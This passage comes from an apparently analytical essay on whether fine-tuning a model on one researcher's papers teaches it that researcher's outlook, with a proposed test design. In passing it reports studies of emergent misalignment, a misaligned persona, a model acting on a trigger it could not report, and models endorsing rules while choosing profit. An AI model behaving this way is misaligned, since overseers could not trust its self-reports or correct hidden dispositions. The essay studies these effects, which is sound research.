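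Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training used by Binder and colleagues. Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its answers to single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its general tendencies rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. Their tentative explanation is that a model computes much of its likely answer when it reads a prompt, and training can teach it to report what it has computed. But no single run of the model shows how often it would do something across many situations, so training can only teach that as a separate fact.

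### Whether the fine-tuning results conflict with this

Models fine-tuned on risky choices or insecure code described themselves accurately, while the models in *Strangers to Themselves* mostly did not. Fine-tuning on gambles produces one large change, and the model's vocabulary already includes a word for it. If a single steering vector can affect both the model's choices and its use of the word "risky", the report can be right without any detailed knowledge of its behavior. There is probably no such vector for the difference between how often a model gives in on law questions and on chemistry questions.

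The scoring also differs. Blandfort and Pawar's method would give a score of zero to a model that correctly reported giving in 60% of the time on average but gave that figure for every subject. A model that correctly describes itself as risky might do just as badly if asked which gambles it tends to avoid. Both sets of results can therefore be right. Models can sometimes report a strong, newly trained disposition yet have little self-knowledge about how their ordinary tendencies vary.

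The fine-tuning results may still be weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they appear. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, the sample questions about risk, code and the word game concern only the model itself, with no control question about another model. Vaugrante and colleagues describe no such control in their methods either. Training did change their models' self-ratings, but a misaligned model might also call other AI systems harmful. In that case, training would have changed its view of AI in general, or its readiness to use the word "harmful", and not only its view of itself.

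Plunkett and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss in this way, because a model could not infer randomly chosen weights from knowledge of AI models in general. They are the better evidence that a report can be about one particular model, whether or not it involves introspection.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) includes a task in which models choose which of two AI systems they are. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports identified themselves as the misaligned system and recognized their harmful outputs as their own. The self-reports of models trained on other data, including insecure code, matched their behavior less closely. The study suggests that even the accurate reports may express a malicious persona in a new setting rather than result from the model examining its internal state.

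Experimenters could also ask the fine-tuned model to rate itself, the model it was before training, and AI assistants in general. If only its rating of itself changed, the report would be about that model in particular. But the model could still be repeating a fact it had learned about itself, so this result would not show that the report was based on its internals.

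## The argument from these results to a researcher's outlook

In most of the experiments on traits, the experimenters chose a trait and produced training text to convey it. A researcher writes papers for other reasons. To conclude that a model trained on those papers would learn the researcher's outlook, one has to accept five premises:

1. The writing carries a stable signal of the researcher's outlook, beyond its topic, genre and field.
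2. A language model can represent that outlook.
3. Training settles on the outlook, and not on something narrower, such as the researcher's style, or broader, such as their school of thought.
4. The outlook attaches to the persona that will answer questions.
5. It then governs the model's judgments on new problems.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only 33% (0.8⁵). The premises are probably not independent, and each can be partly true, but the conclusion can be doubtful even with fairly good evidence for every premise.

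### A signal of outlook in the writing

Models can identify people from writing the models have never seen. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models 15,136 unpublished, anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020 and asked who wrote each one. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them, without web access or a list of candidates. Its information about the reviewers must have come from other texts, so something recognizable carries over from one kind of writing to another. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her even from her high-school writing and from drafts in genres she had never published in, though this was one person's test.

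However, clues to who wrote a text may not reveal the writer's outlook. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed one published review to a particular wellbeing researcher and listed the clues it had used. The only clue that had much to do with outlook was the reviewer's specialist position on how economic growth affects wellbeing in the long run. The others were the reviewer's claim to be primarily a wellbeing researcher, British spelling, and slightly non-native syntax.

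A paper's topic is another clue to who wrote it. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords about each of 34 new papers and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model was right 76% of the time. The full text clearly helps, but part of the improvement comes from style and citations.

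Research on recognizing authors across genres does not settle the matter, because it mostly looks for style. In *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025) trained their system to ignore subject matter and rely on an author's linguistic patterns. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) calls it an open question whether style can be separated from content, and cites a study in which several supposedly topic-neutral features of style varied with the topic.

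Two results suggest that the signal comes from more than style. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon reword texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning, then asked Argon and Opus 5.5 who had written them. On a collection of private reviews by six researchers, both models' accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%. Much of the signal came from style, but some remained in the content.

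The other result concerns outlook more directly. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built a research tool that reads five papers a user chooses and writes a profile of how that person does research and what they believe, with statements such as "Your papers argue evaluations should move beyond metrics to online studies." In interviews, 21 computer scientists were satisfied with 73% of what the tool produced, including the profiles, and one said it had found "very important positions" they would claim. The evidence is limited, because users could choose papers they admired as well as papers they had written, and people may accept a statement that would fit most of their colleagues. The tool also had the papers in its prompt, so the study doesn't show what a model would learn by training on them.

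### A person or a type

Before any fine-tuning, a model has much of what it would need to represent an outlook. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after its training as an assistant. The model may even represent individual people if they are well known. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate how familiar it was with each conference reviewer's name. It identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated most familiar and none of those by people it did not know.

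The same knowledge helps a model imitate someone. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit users, had it write comments in their style, and then asked it who had written them. It recognized at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 users whom it knew and could recognize from real comments, and for none of the 149 users whom it neither knew nor could recognize.

Most researchers are probably closer to the second group. When a model trains on the work of someone it barely knows, it may use the nearest concept it already has, which may be a type of researcher rather than that person. In *Ask an LLM*, Carrigan gave Claude Opus 4.5 a page from an unpublished draft. Because the page cited Margaret Archer and used her terms, the model inferred that the author was probably a sociologist or social theorist in or near the critical realist school. This was a sensible start, but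 a model that went no further would give the opinions of a typical critical realist.

Studies of digital twins, which are models set up to answer as particular people, suggest that detailed data about a person often adds little to a model's predictions beyond what demographic information provides. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins based on rich data about each person predicted that person's answers with an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins based only on demographic information and 0.629 for random answers.

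Plunkett and colleagues provide the best reply. Their models learned five random weights for each of 100 characters, from 50 choices per character. No familiar type of person has those weights, so training can give a model preferences that match no existing type. But each choice stated the same five attributes, whereas a researcher's papers rarely list everything the researcher weighed. The result makes it plausible that a model could learn an unusual balance of familiar considerations, but gives less reason to expect it to learn a consideration for which it has no concept.

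A model may also have learned more about a person than a quick test shows. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated only a little familiar, its accuracy was 8% at the lowest reasoning effort and 38% at the highest. There were only 19 such accounts, but the result suggests that an experimenter who allows no written reasoning could miss what a model has learned only weakly.

### Style, outlook or school of thought

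A model can learn one of several explanations that fit its training examples. In the cheese experiment by Li and colleagues, the reasons given in earlier documents determined which value a model learned from identical conversations. A researcher's papers also have several explanations, and style is an easy one to learn because it helps a model predict almost every sentence, while a habit of judgment may affect only a few sentences in a paper.

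*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) shows how well training can capture an author's voice. Once a model had trained on an author's complete works, readers with graduate training in creative writing often came to prefer its passages to those of expert human writers. They praised the model's idiosyncratic narrative voice. Their preferences do not show whether the model would have chosen the author's subjects or shared the author's view of them.

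A model could also learn the standards of a whole field. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, turned published articles into short pitches containing only the research question and theory. They fine-tuned models to predict from each pitch which of four journal tiers had published the article. In management research, the best fine-tuned model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time. Eleven frontier models averaged 31.1%, even though their prompt contained criteria derived from experts.

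This result is encouraging because training on examples conveyed a kind of judgment that written criteria did not. But the model learned the field's judgment, and it could still miss how one member of the field judges. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies in which individual reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

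Balepur and colleagues saw confusions of this kind in the problems users reported with their profiles. In 12.8% of those problems, the tool presented a convention of the field, such as listing a paper's contributions, as a personal trait. In another 17.9%, it presented something true of some papers as true of the person in general.

More varied texts should narrow the possibilities. The odds calculation from the cheese experiment applies here too, with a particular person and a familiar type as the two explanations. Suppose the type starts out 1,000 times more likely because the model saw it often in pretraining. Ten independent texts, each twice as likely to come from the person, would make the odds about even, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Two independent essays that state unusual reasons, each 32 times as likely to come from the person, would have the same effect. A text equally likely to come from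 either doesn't change the odds, so a few essays that explain a researcher's reasons might teach a model more about that researcher than a hundred conventional papers.

### The persona that answers

Traits can pass from human characters to the Assistant. In *Story Imprinting*, the Assistant picked up an unstated dislike of spreadsheets, and it generally adopted more traits from characters who resembled it. Marks and colleagues' theory also predicts some transfer, because it treats training text as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

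But a trait can stay tied to the setting in which a model learned it. The forum post *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* describes models trained on misaligned conversations that began with strange system prompts. These models became less broadly misaligned than usual. They behaved badly on subjects like those in the training data, or on any subject when the strange prompt was present. A journal article is also a distinctive setting, so a researcher's judgment that a model learns from articles could stay tied to that setting too.

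Someone who wants the model to stand in for the researcher can address it by the researcher's name or prompt it with the opening of a paper. In the experiment with strange prompts, the right cue brought out the behavior even on new subjects. A developer who wants the default Assistant to have the outlook faces a harder problem, because ordinary conversations contain no such cue.

### Judgments on new problems

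Mukherjee and colleagues provide the best evidence that a learned trait will spread to new subjects. Across five models, they could largely predict how far a trait would spread by measuring how strongly the model had learned it. A developer may be able to increase the spread. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B to give unsafe medical advice, the slope of this relationship was 0.82 for questions about extreme sports. When they updated only the first three layers, it rose to 1.15. Another model showed no such gain on a different pair of subjects.

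These experiments used only unsafe advice and sycophancy. Both are simple enough to describe in a few words, and a model can apply them to any question. Predicting how one person will judge a new problem requires knowing where that person differs from other people, and models are poor at this. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), models' average predictions for 133 survey questions correlated well with people's average answers (0.77). But in all four datasets, the other participants' average answer predicted an individual's answer better than the model did, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. One of the models had been fine-tuned on 170 earlier studies.

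*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that when models filled in personality questionnaires from a person's writing, the answers often stayed close to the population average or to the model's defaults. GPT-4 did better, but only on some traits.

These results do not rule out a model learning a researcher's outlook. The survey models did not train on one person's arguments at length, and an epidemiologist's essays about evidence probably reveal more about how they would handle a contaminated water supply than a personal profile reveals about a survey answer. But the survey results show that a model can easily look accurate. If most epidemiologists would close the same wells, a model that correctly predicts this epidemiologist's choice may have learned only what epidemiologists usually think.

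### The objection from uniform datasets

Another objection applies to the experiments themselves. Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), including some trained on synthetic documents, on bad advice, and on numbers generated by a model with a preference for cats. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts, then averaged the difference in activations across the texts at each of the first five tokens.

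This difference revealed what the fine-tuning had been about. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words closest to the difference included "culinary". When the researchers added the difference to that model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about baking cakes. An AI agent given such clues identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only prompt each model, up to 50 times, identified it for 39%.

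Minder and colleagues think the cause is that all the examples in such a dataset share a meaning. A model can then predict each example slightly better by keeping that meaning active for every input. When they canceled the constant shift in three small models, all three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training on conversations left little or no trace of this kind.

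Many experiments on traits use uniform data, which may partly explain why single steering vectors can reproduce a taste for risk. A researcher's papers vary much more, so training on them might not push a model consistently toward the researcher's outlook. Any consistent push might be toward the subject instead, since soil is the most obvious thing a soil chemist's papers have in common.

Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 synthetic documents. Adding even a tenth as much web text as documents made the traces much weaker, and adding twice as much mostly removed them. A Llama model also learned the false facts less strongly, but the effect was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma models, so learning does not always depend on a strong constant shift. Similarly, when Graham and colleagues added ordinary responses to their economics answers, the political shift weakened but did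 not disappear. A model would therefore probably still learn an outlook from a varied corpus, but more weakly than these experiments suggest. However, both mixtures contained a large block of text designed around one thing, unlike a researcher's collected papers.

### Hard cases

A researcher may hold a standard view for unusual reasons. Suppose a statistician urges scientists to publish their analysis plans before collecting data. Most statisticians who recommend this want to stop people from choosing an analysis after seeing the results, but this one mainly wants other teams to have a plan they can copy. Both reasons lead to the same advice for most studies, so a model's predictions would probably reflect the common one. But the advice would differ for a study nobody could repeat, such as a survey taken hours after an earthquake, because this statistician would care much less about the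 plan. A model could predict that only if the statistician had explained the reason somewhere or discussed a similar case.

A researcher's taste also shows in the problems they avoid, but their papers reveal little about those. A problem may be missing because the researcher judged it unpromising, lacked the equipment for it or never thought of it. Models are prone to guess wrongly about such omissions. In Balepur and colleagues' study, 12.2% of the problems users reported with their profiles were false contrasts of the form "You are X, not Y". Gong and colleagues' models could compare ideas from all four tiers of journal, but one person's publications include only the projects that person finished. Referee reports and notes on abandoned projects would be more useful, because they record what the researcher turned down and often why.

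It is hard to tell whose outlook a model has learned from co-authored papers. Desai and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named any of a paper's authors, but they matched reviews to individual reviewers, so their results on reviews are better evidence that a model can recognize one person. A model trained on a laboratory head's papers might learn the habits of the students who wrote the first drafts. It helps if a researcher has had many different co-authors, because traits that recur across all the papers are more likely to come from that researcher, although they could also come from the field. If two people always publish together, only what each writes alone can distinguish their outlooks.

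Some researchers change their minds. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained simple agents to pursue one goal and then another, with goals defined by features such as shape and color. The agents still valued features of the first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal did not involve them. When the goals shared a feature, the agents also learned to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. If language models behave similarly, a model trained on a researcher's papers in order of publication might keep the old position, especially if the new one has much in common with it. Mixing all the papers could instead produce a compromise that the researcher never held. An essay in which the researcher explains the change would be especially valuable for training, because it shows what evidence was enough to persuade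 them.

Finally, researchers describe views to reject them, and *Negation Neglect* raises the worry that a model will absorb the rejected view. *Story Imprinting* suggests a different outcome, since its models learned the quirks of both kinds of character and showed whichever fitted the persona they were playing. A model trained on a critic's essays might learn both positions, answer as the critic by default, and defend the rejected view when a prompt sounds like one of its supporters. This would do little harm if the two voices were easy to tell apart. The risk is greater when the critic sets out an opponent's case as patiently as their own, and may reveal their disagreement only in the last few paragraphs.

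## Models trained on one person's writing, and a test for outlook

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then put the same questions to the model and collected four answers to each, without selecting the best. For each question, participants saw all five answers and tried to identify Dennett's.

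Guessing would pick out Dennett's own answer 20% of the time. The 25 experts on his work picked it out 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected about 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well as the experts, at 48%, and ordinary participants did little better than guessing. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

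If the experts guessed at random among all five answers whenever they didn't recognize Dennett's, a score of 51% would mean they recognized it only about 39% of the time (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51). This result is striking because GPT-3 is far weaker than current models.

### Passing for the author and predicting the author

The experts judged which answer sounded most like Dennett, but an answer can sound like him while stating something he would reject. Suppose someone asks the model four times whether an octopus can be embarrassed, and it answers yes twice and no twice, each time with a Dennett-like analogy. Any of the four answers might fool an expert, but at least two get Dennett's view wrong. Schwitzgebel and colleagues warn that their model did not reliably give Dennett's views.

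Conversely, a model could always reach Dennett's conclusion but explain it in the prose of an instruction manual. Nobody would mistake its answers for his, but it would still be the better model for someone who wanted to know what he would think of a new argument.

Even a correct answer might show little about outlook. Dennett published for decades on the central questions of philosophy, so the training text could often have contained his answer. To show that it had learned how he judges things, the model would have to correctly answer a question he had never discussed.

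### What studies of single authors measure

Most later studies of this kind measure style. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 writers, nearly all from creative writing programs, compete with AI models at imitating acclaimed authors. The same writers then judged pairs of passages without knowing which ones people had written. They preferred the human-written passage in 82.7% of cases when the AI had only been given a prompt, but preferred the AI's passage in 62% when it had been fine-tuned on an author's complete works.

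The judges rated writing quality and faithfulness to the author's style. The training method also left the model little to learn about the author's opinions. According to the companion study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, each training example described the content of an excerpt and asked for it in the author's voice, so the model didn't have to decide what to say.

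A model can need a fair amount of text to learn a writer's style, and it would presumably need more to learn a habit of judgment. In *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) trained Llama 2 on ten authors, including Jane Austen and P. G. Wodehouse. After training on about 80,000 tokens of an author's work, a classifier could name the author being imitated 88% of the time. This fell to 44% with 35% of that text and to 11% with 5%, which is about chance for ten authors.

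One study that did measure opinions, *Beyond Profile* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), trained a small Qwen model on 638 essays by the Chinese writer Lu Xun and on questions about them. One multiple-choice question was why literature in China has not changed much. Lu Xun's answer is that there had been no real revolution to change it, while GPT-4o attributed this to the influence of old-school writers. The trained model answered 88.0% of these questions correctly, compared with 78.7% for the original Qwen model and 73.4% for GPT-4o.

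These questions test whether the model knows what Lu Xun wrote. The researchers had GPT-4o write each question from a particular essay, with instructions not to go beyond it, and the model had trained on those essays. On open questions, an AI judge gave the trained model and GPT-4o the same score for content (3.21 out of 5), though two human judges put the trained model somewhat ahead (3.76 to 3.49). The trained model had a much clearer lead in imitating Lu Xun's style, with a style-matching score of 0.94 compared with 0.53 for the next best model.

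The researchers in the Lu Xun study also rewrote the essays in the third person, with phrases such as "Lu Xun points out", to help the model distinguish his position from the ideas he was discussing. This could help with authors who describe views in order to reject them. A model trained this way might learn what Lu Xun thinks without adopting his views, but the later training questions addressed the model as "you", which may have counteracted this.

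*MirrorMind*, which retrieves a scientist's papers instead of training on them, comes closer to testing a scientist's choices. For 200 scientists, the system had to pick which of ten papers each one wrote next. It was right 49% to 52% of the time, depending on the underlying model, compared with 37% to 42% for the same models without its memory of the scientist's work. But scientists usually stay near their last topic, so a system can do well on this test mostly by knowing what they work on. It could predict two scientists in the same specialty equally well even if they had opposite standards of evidence.

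### Predicting one person's answers

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites the best-known results on digital twins. In one study, models built from interviews and surveys reproduced people's answers 86% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again later. Twins built from Twin-2K-500, a dataset with more than 500 answers per person, reached about 88% on a similar comparison.

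*Item-Mean Surrogates* recalculated the Twin-2K-500 result and added a baseline that predicts each question's average answer for every person. The twins reached 89.0% of people's own consistency, and the baseline reached 92.6%. A score near 90% therefore requires no information about the individual. The researchers also reviewed 77 papers and found six that applied such models and compared them with each person's answers across several questions, but none of the six reported this baseline.

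Their remedy is to subtract the average. If z is a person's answer to a question and z̄ is the average answer to it, the person's departure from the average is

d = z − z̄.

They also subtract the average, z̄, from the model's prediction, then check whether the two differences are correlated. A model that always predicts the average has a difference of zero on every question, so it gets no credit.

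The Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the researchers could estimate how much of each person's departure from the typical answer was stable. About 61% of the variation in these departures was stable, and the digital twins' predictions accounted for only 5.3%. Nearly all the stable variation was specific to particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but cilantro less. The twins' predictions captured about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while people's own earlier answers captured 58%.

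Fine-tuning on human answers made this worse. The share of variation explained by the model's question-specific departures fell from 4.3% to 1.7% in one dataset and from 5.7% to 0.5% in another. In the first dataset, fine-tuning also widened the spread of the model's answers from 63% to 93% of the spread in people's answers, without bringing them closer to the right person's opinions. These models were trained on short answers from many people, so the result may not apply to a model trained on one person's essays.

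The twins did much better on ten questions about support for policies, where they explained 13.4% of the variation in this way, than on 29 others, where they explained 0.4%. A person's record probably helps more when it bears on the question. A researcher's papers may therefore be a good guide to how that researcher would judge a new study, even if they don't help predict unrelated tastes.

Averages can also hide which people a model gets wrong. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, GPT-4's average error for people's openness to experience was 0.50 on a five-point scale with their Facebook posts, only a little better than 0.58 without them. The error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. A model that assumed everyone was fairly open would produce much the same pattern.

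Experts are no easier to simulate. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared simulated physicists and philosophers of science with real ones on 30 philosophical statements. Average agreement with the statements differed by only 8% to 9%, but the simulated experts disagreed with one another less than the real ones did. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), simulations of individual security experts matched those experts' answers only weakly, and repeated runs with the same expert's profile gave only partly overlapping answers.

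### Seven quantum researchers

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the question of scientific outlook. Seven quantum algorithms researchers chose between pairs of research proposals. The system could learn from 15 of each researcher's choices and then had to predict 10 more.

It began with a general model of which proposals are better, based on the verdicts of AI judges that could see how the research had turned out. It then adjusted this model to each researcher, for example by giving more weight to novelty or adding a rule for certain kinds of proposal. A prediction counted as correct only if it stayed the same when the two proposals swapped places, and choices the researcher felt sure about counted for more.

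| Method | Score on the researchers' own choices |
|---|---|
| General model | 0.680 |
| General model adjusted to each person | 0.693 |
| GPT-5.5 with the 15 choices in its prompt | 0.479 |
| GPT-5.5 with a profile written from those choices | 0.481 |

There were only 70 held-out choices, so a gain of 0.013 amounts to about one more correct choice. The researchers' tastes did differ, since two of them made opposite choices between the same proposals. The full system reproduced more of these disagreements than a version that only changed the weights, but 15 choices were evidently not enough to improve much on the general model.

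Fan and colleagues also found that 20 researchers in several fields engaged more with proposals ranked by the adjusted system. However, they compared it with a model that had the person's history in its prompt, so much of the effect may come from the general model. How far prompting falls short also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 5, the written profile scored 0.634, close to the adjusted system's 0.664.

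This system learned from choices without any change to the underlying language model's weights, so it does not show what a model would learn from training on the same people's papers.

### How to test for an outlook

A direct test would be to train a model on one researcher's writing and ask it to predict that researcher's judgments on unfamiliar subjects. Success would support all five premises of the argument, but failure would not show which of them was false.

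The experimenter would first delete explicit statements of outlook from the training text, such as "I distrust results from a single laboratory". Otherwise the model could learn the outlook from these descriptions alone. Two other models could screen the text, as in *Story Imprinting*, and a person could check a sample of what remained. The experimenter would probably have to remove interviews, prefaces and other people's profiles of the researcher entirely.

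Liu and colleagues kept their models from learning names by leaving the names in the text but not training the model to predict them. That would be risky here, because the model would still process "I distrust results from a single laboratory" while learning to predict the sentences that follow, and could learn to connect the two. Deleting the passages from the training text is safer, and the experimenter should save them for later use.

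Someone else should then write questions on subjects the researcher has never written about. Each should ask for a decision, such as whether to close a well after one positive test, because the model could answer questions about general principles by reciting its training text. The researcher and perhaps twenty colleagues each answer in private before seeing any of the model's answers. The researcher answers again a few weeks later. If they change their mind about a quarter of the questions, no model can fairly be expected to predict every answer.

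The tuned model's score means little until the experimenter compares it with several others.

| Comparison | What it would suggest if it did as well as the tuned model |
|---|---|
| The colleagues' average or majority answer | The tuned model may know only what the field thinks |
| The untuned model, given the researcher's name | Pretraining had already taught the model enough |
| The untuned model, given the same texts in its prompt | Reading the texts is enough, and training adds nothing |
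| A model tuned on a colleague's writing | Training on any similar papers has the same effect |

The comparison with an untuned model that has the texts in its prompt is mainly practical. If that model did as well as the tuned one, training might still have conveyed the outlook, but a developer could get the same result without training. The prompt should contain the cleaned texts, so that neither model sees the deleted statements.

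The strictest comparison is with a model trained on the colleague's writing, because training on any soil chemist's papers might make a model more cautious, more technical and more willing to disagree with a majority. The colleague should work on similar subjects, and both models should train on the same amount of text in the same format.

An even better approach would be to train models on several researchers and test every model against every researcher. Each model should predict its own researcher best. *Item-Mean Surrogates* did something similar by reassigning the twins' predictions to other participants. The share of variation explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%, which shows that the twins' small success came from information about the individual.

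### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An epidemiologist answers 40 yes-or-no questions and disagrees with most colleagues on 12 of them. The table compares three ways of predicting the answers.

| Predictor | All 40 questions | The 28 where the epidemiologist agrees with the majority | The 12 where the epidemiologist disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the majority's answer | 28 | 28 | 0 |
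| Tuned model | 31 | 26 | 5 |
| Flip a coin (average result) | 20 | 14 | 6 |

The tuned model scored 78% overall, only slightly better than the 70% from always giving the majority's answer. But it correctly predicted 5 of the 12 answers where this epidemiologist differs from the majority, all of which the majority's answer misses.

Those 5 correct answers aren't evidence by themselves, since coin flips would get 6 on average. But coin flips would also get half of the other 28 questions wrong, because they disagree with the majority half the time. The tuned model disagreed with the majority only 7 times and was right in 5 of them. An experimenter has to report both columns, because a model could otherwise score well just by disagreeing with the majority often.

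To see whether chance could explain this, imagine a model that picks 7 of the 40 questions at random and disagrees with the majority on those. On average it would hit 7 × 12/40 = 2.1 of the 12 real disagreements, and its total score would fall to about 25. Its probability of hitting 5 or more is

P = [C(12,5) × C(28,2) + C(12,6) × C(28,1) + C(12,7)] / C(40,7) ≈ 0.017,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. So random contrariness would do this well less than 2% of the time.

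It is harder to establish whether the tuned model predicts more accurately than the majority. The two differ on only 7 questions, with the model right on 5 and the majority right on 2. If they were equally accurate, the model would do at least this well 23% of the time. The 40 answers can therefore be fairly good evidence that the model has learned something about where the epidemiologist disagrees with colleagues, but poor evidence that it should replace a poll of them.

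Even the 2% figure may be too encouraging, because disagreement is more likely on some questions than others. If colleagues split 11 to 9 on a question, both the epidemiologist and any model could easily end up on the minority side. The model tuned on a colleague's writing provides a check. If it also found 4 of the 12, there would be very little evidence that training on this epidemiologist's writing in particular made a difference. The evidence would be much stronger if it found none.

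Twelve disagreements are too few to measure the model's ability precisely. If it finds 5 of 12, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 19% to 68%. With 400 questions and the same proportions, the model would find 50 of 120, and the interval would narrow to about 33% to 51%. Its total score of 310 against 280 would then be very hard to explain by luck.

Few researchers will answer 400 questions, but each answer would carry more information if they rated how strongly they favor a decision from 0 to 100. Suppose colleagues average 60 on closing the well and the epidemiologist answers 20, which is 40 points lower. A model that predicts 45 is only 15 points below their average, so it gets the direction right but underestimates the strength. If answers were scored only as yes or no, the same prediction could count as a success and the underestimate would not show up.

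More questions help only if they are different enough. Ten questions about whether a sample is too small might all depend on one habit, so a model that had learned only that habit would seem to have learned ten things. The experimenter should also repeat the training from different random starting points and ask each question several times, since the simulated security experts did not always answer the same question the same way.

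### The tuned model's account of its outlook

The experimenter could also ask the tuned model how it decides what to believe. The deleted passages contain the researcher's own statements about this, and the model has not trained on them. Judges could read the model's answer alongside these passages and similar statements from other researchers in the field, and try to match it to the right researcher. If they succeeded, the model would have worked out from the papers how the researcher decides what to believe, and been able to describe it.

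A description can also include reasons that don't show in yes-or-no answers. If a model tuned on the statistician's papers wrote that analysis plans are mainly for other teams to copy, the experimenter could write new questions on which that reason leads to an unusual decision, and check whether the model makes that decision.

Like the experiments on self-knowledge, the description needs a control question about AI assistants in general. Asking the model a similar question about a typical epidemiologist would show whether it is describing this researcher's outlook or the field's.

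The description cannot replace the predictions, because a model might describe the epidemiologist's standards perfectly and still side with the majority on all 12 disagreements. The models trained on the shipping charter similarly kept endorsing its rules while choosing profit. Another model might predict several of the disagreements but describe itself in platitudes, like the model that acted on a trigger it could not report.
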